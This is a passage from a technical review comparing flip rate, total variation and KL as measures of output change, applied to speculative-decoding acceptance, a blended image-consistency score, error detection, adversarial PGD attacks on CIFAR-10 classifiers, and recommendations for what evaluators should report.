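Greedy acceptance depends on where flips occur as well as how often. If each token had the same independent chance of acceptance α, a round with n drafted tokens would produce (1 − αⁿ⁺¹)/(1 − α) tokens on average, including the one from the target model. For five drafted tokens, that is 3.7 at an acceptance rate of 80% and 4.7 at 90%.

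Assuming that disagreements are independent made the predicted acceptance too high for all 43 pairs, by just over two percentage points on average. Real disagreements cluster, so the round after a disagreement often starts where another is likely, and if its first token is rejected, the rest of the draft is wasted. Using the actual sequence of agreements and disagreements reduced the average error to about 1%. For sampled decoding, one minus total variation predicted acceptance with an average error of 1.3% for compressed copies and 1.0% for smaller models. The formula is exact for each token, so these errors come from measuring total variation on text other than what sampling produced.

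Felicio then tested twelve target-draft pairs, covering two target models, in vLLM on mathematics and programming tasks. Total variation predicted greedy acceptance with average errors of 1.1% to 2.4%. KL's errors were 2.5% to 5.1% on mathematics and 18% to 22% on code. Under sampling, the errors were 1.2% to 7.7% for total variation and 3.1% to 22.7% for KL, although KL did better on mathematics for both targets.

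Predicting acceptance well wasn't enough to choose the fastest draft. Combined with a simple estimate of running time, total variation selected drafts that reached 85% to 100% of the best measured speedup, compared with 93% to 100% for KL. The estimate relied on running time being proportional to the size of a model's weights, which was not true of the quantized models.

According to Zhou and colleagues, one draft method is faster than another only if its gain in tokens per round is proportionally larger than its increase in time per round. On their less predictable tasks, the Eagle-3 method produced 3.67 tokens per round and DFlash produced 3.19, but Eagle-3 made the target 2.05 times as fast, compared with 2.24 times for DFlash.

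Their results also show that the better draft can depend on whether the system uses its label or its probabilities. With a sampled target, their own method, DCore, was the fastest in all eight settings with greedy drafts, while another method, DSpark, was the fastest in all eight with sampled drafts. On the more predictable tasks for an 8-billion-parameter target, with up to 16 tokens checked per round, DCore reached 613 tokens per second with greedy drafts, compared with 594 for DSpark. With sampled drafts, DSpark reached 661, compared with 630 for DCore.

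DCore drafts each token without using the ones drafted just before it. This does little harm if those earlier tokens are the most likely ones, but a sampled draft can contain an unlikely token that changes what should follow. For methods like DCore, the acceptance rate was 38 to 43 percentage points lower after an accepted token that was not the target model's most likely token than after one that was. For methods like DSpark, which use the preceding tokens, the difference was only 8 to 9 points.

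A measure that predicts acceptance well isn't always the best one for training a draft model. *TVP* (Sharma, 2026) shows that the gradient of total variation almost vanishes when the draft gives very little probability to the tokens it underrates. Suppose these tokens have a total probability of 0.5 in the target and 0.001 in the draft. The gradient with respect to the logits then has size 0.002 for total variation and 0.998 for KL, so training on total variation would barely correct the draft. In Sharma's experiments, total variation worked well for fine-tuning an existing draft model, but training from scratch benefited from adding some KL.

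### A single blended score

An evaluator could also combine label changes and score changes into one number. Kalita and Singh test such a score, using the six mild operations from their conformal certificate. For each image they compute:

- label stability S, the fraction of operations that leave the label unchanged
- confidence deviation D, the average absolute change in the highest probability

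The consistency score is the average of S and 1 − D. Two images with very different behaviour can have the same score:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations that flip the label | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Label stability | 1.000 | 0.833 |
| Confidence deviation | 0.200 | 0.033 |
| Consistency score | 0.900 | 0.900 |

Suppose every operation lowers the confidence for the first image from 0.95 to 0.75. A filter that uses only the label would treat all six copies like the original, while a rule that requires a confidence of 0.9 would reject all six. The second image's label flip would affect the filter, although the image's scores barely change. Kalita and Singh acknowledge that many combinations of S and D give the same combined score, so they always report S and D alongside it.

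One minus the consistency score is half the flip rate plus half the confidence deviation, which has the same form as the two-term bound with C and L both equal to ½. The score therefore treats one flip in six operations as equal to an average change in confidence of 16.7 percentage points. For a component with C = 10 and L = 1, label flips would need ten times as much weight as changes in confidence.

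The consistency score can also be high for a badly calibrated network. Kalita and Singh trained the last layer of a network for only 50 steps, which gave it an accuracy of 79% but an average confidence of 26%. Its probabilities were so evenly spread that they barely changed under perturbation, and its average consistency score was 0.945, almost the same as the fully trained network's 0.955.

### Detecting errors on ordinary images

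Kalita and Singh ran 201 evaluations to test whether the consistency score detects wrong predictions better than the network's confidence, which is its highest probability on the original image. They compared the two using AUROC, the chance that a random correct prediction scores higher than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Networks | Evaluations | Confidence | Consistency score | Label stability alone |
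|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained convolutional networks, new last layer | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Pretrained transformers, new last layer | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen mixed networks | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles of five last layers | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

Confidence was better in every group. For the pretrained (frozen) convolutional networks, the difference was 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073), and the consistency score took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, where a second check would be most useful, label stability was no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.508.

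Changing the formula didn't help much. Replacing the change in the highest probability with total variation raised the AUROC for the frozen convolutional networks from 0.819 to 0.828, still well below the 0.876 for confidence. Even the best weighting of S and D, chosen using the test results, improved the AUROC by less than 0.001.

S and D depend only on the original logits and on how far the six operations move them. The original logits are available without running any operation, so S and D can add information only through these displacements. Kalita and Singh prove a redundancy condition for the two measures. If, among images with the same original logits, the displacements are independent of whether the prediction is correct, then S and D can't improve on the best error detector that uses the logits alone.

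When the images were sorted into ten groups by logit margin, wrong predictions moved barely further than correct ones in the same group (AUROC 0.515). By the flip inequality, a flip needs a small margin or a large displacement. If displacement doesn't distinguish wrong predictions from correct ones, a flip mostly indicates a small margin, which can already be calculated from the original logits.

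The test is weaker than the condition because images with similar margins can have different logits. The condition also concerns the best possible detector, and confidence may not be that detector. For the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, averaging the confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies of each image gave an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for confidence on the original alone. Averaging the scores from the extra runs was more useful than counting disagreements among them.

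### Attacked images

The redundancy condition can fail when an attack distorts the original logits, because confidence can then be high for the wrong reason. A mild blur may partly undo the attack and move an attacked image's logits much further than those of an ordinary image with the same confidence. Kalita and Singh predicted that consistency would do better in this case, then tested the prediction with PGD attacks on the 14 networks trained fully on CIFAR-10. In the table, an AUROC above 0.5 means the score tends to be higher for ordinary images than for attacked ones.

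| Score | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Label stability | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 |
| Consistency score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Stability of the internal representation | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

The consistency score did much better than confidence at every budget, and the stability of the network's internal values just before its last layer did better still. But an AUROC of 0.023 for confidence means that attacked images almost always had higher confidence than ordinary ones, so a detector that flags unusually high confidence would score 0.977. This reversed detector would beat the consistency score at 4/255 and 8/255, but not at 2/255, where it would score 0.630. However, an attacker could easily evade it by stopping as soon as the label flips instead of driving the confidence up.

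An attacker who knows about the consistency score can evade it too. Kalita and Singh changed the attack so that it also tries to keep the new label and its confidence stable under the six operations, and ran it on four of the networks. The results at a budget of 8/255 depend on how much weight the attack gives to stability:

| Weight on stability | Attacks that succeed | AUROC of the consistency score |
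|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

With a weight of 5, attacked images are more stable than ordinary ones, so the detector fails completely, but most of the attacks also fail to fool the network. They conclude that an attacker can rarely fool the network while keeping the image stable. The middle row is less reassuring, because the attack still works on 86% of images and the detector performs much closer to chance. They tried only one such attack, with 20 steps, and do not claim robustness.

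### New kinds of distortion

Random noise can also make a network too confident. On images with four kinds of added noise, the consistency score's AUROC for detecting errors was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the logit margin's. Blur was the most useful operation, probably because it removes some of the noise.

To use this in practice, one would combine consistency with confidence in a single detector and train the detector on examples. The benefit depended on which examples it had seen:

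| Examples used to train the detector | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | +0.13 |
| Other kinds of noise | +0.067 |
| Distortions other than noise | +0.002 |
| Ordinary images | +0.009 |

The gain nearly disappeared when the detector's training data contained no noise. On blurred images, a detector trained on other distortions did 0.046 worse with the consistency measures than without them. The measures therefore help mainly against distortions that have already been found and labelled, where a second check is least needed.

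### What to report for each component

The right measure depends on what the component does with the classifier's output:

| Component | What to report |
|---|---|
| Acts on the label, such as a filter, a cache that needs identical outputs or a greedy drafting system | Flip rate on the component's own inputs, by type of flip |
| Averages the probabilities or samples from them | Average total variation, and the average change in the component's own result |
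| Compares the score with a threshold | Share of inputs that cross that threshold, in each direction |
| Ranks inputs or abstains | Error rate among the inputs it keeps, at the coverage it uses |
| Uses both the label and the score | Flip rate and average total variation, measured on the same inputs |

One measure is enough for a component that uses only the labels or only the scores. Reporting both is safer when it isn't known how others will use a classifier, because combining them into one number fixes the relative importance of flips and score changes in advance. Suppose one compressed copy of a model has a flip rate of 2% and an average total variation of 0.03, and another, made by deleting layers, has a flip rate of 1% and an average total variation of 0.10. The table gives the two-term bound for two components, along with an equally weighted average of the two measures.

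| | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Bound with C = 10, L = 1 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Bound with C = 1, L = 10 | 0.32 | 1.01 |
| Equally weighted average | 0.025 | 0.055 |

The average favours the first copy, although the second has the smaller upper bound on harm for a component that depends mostly on the label. The copy with the smaller bound wouldn't necessarily do less harm. Readers can calculate either bound or any weighted average from the two measures, but they can't recover the two measures from the average alone.

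The flip rate and the average score change, even reported together, don't show which inputs changed. If evaluators publish each input's probabilities before and after the perturbation, readers can see which inputs changed and count how many crossed their own thresholds.
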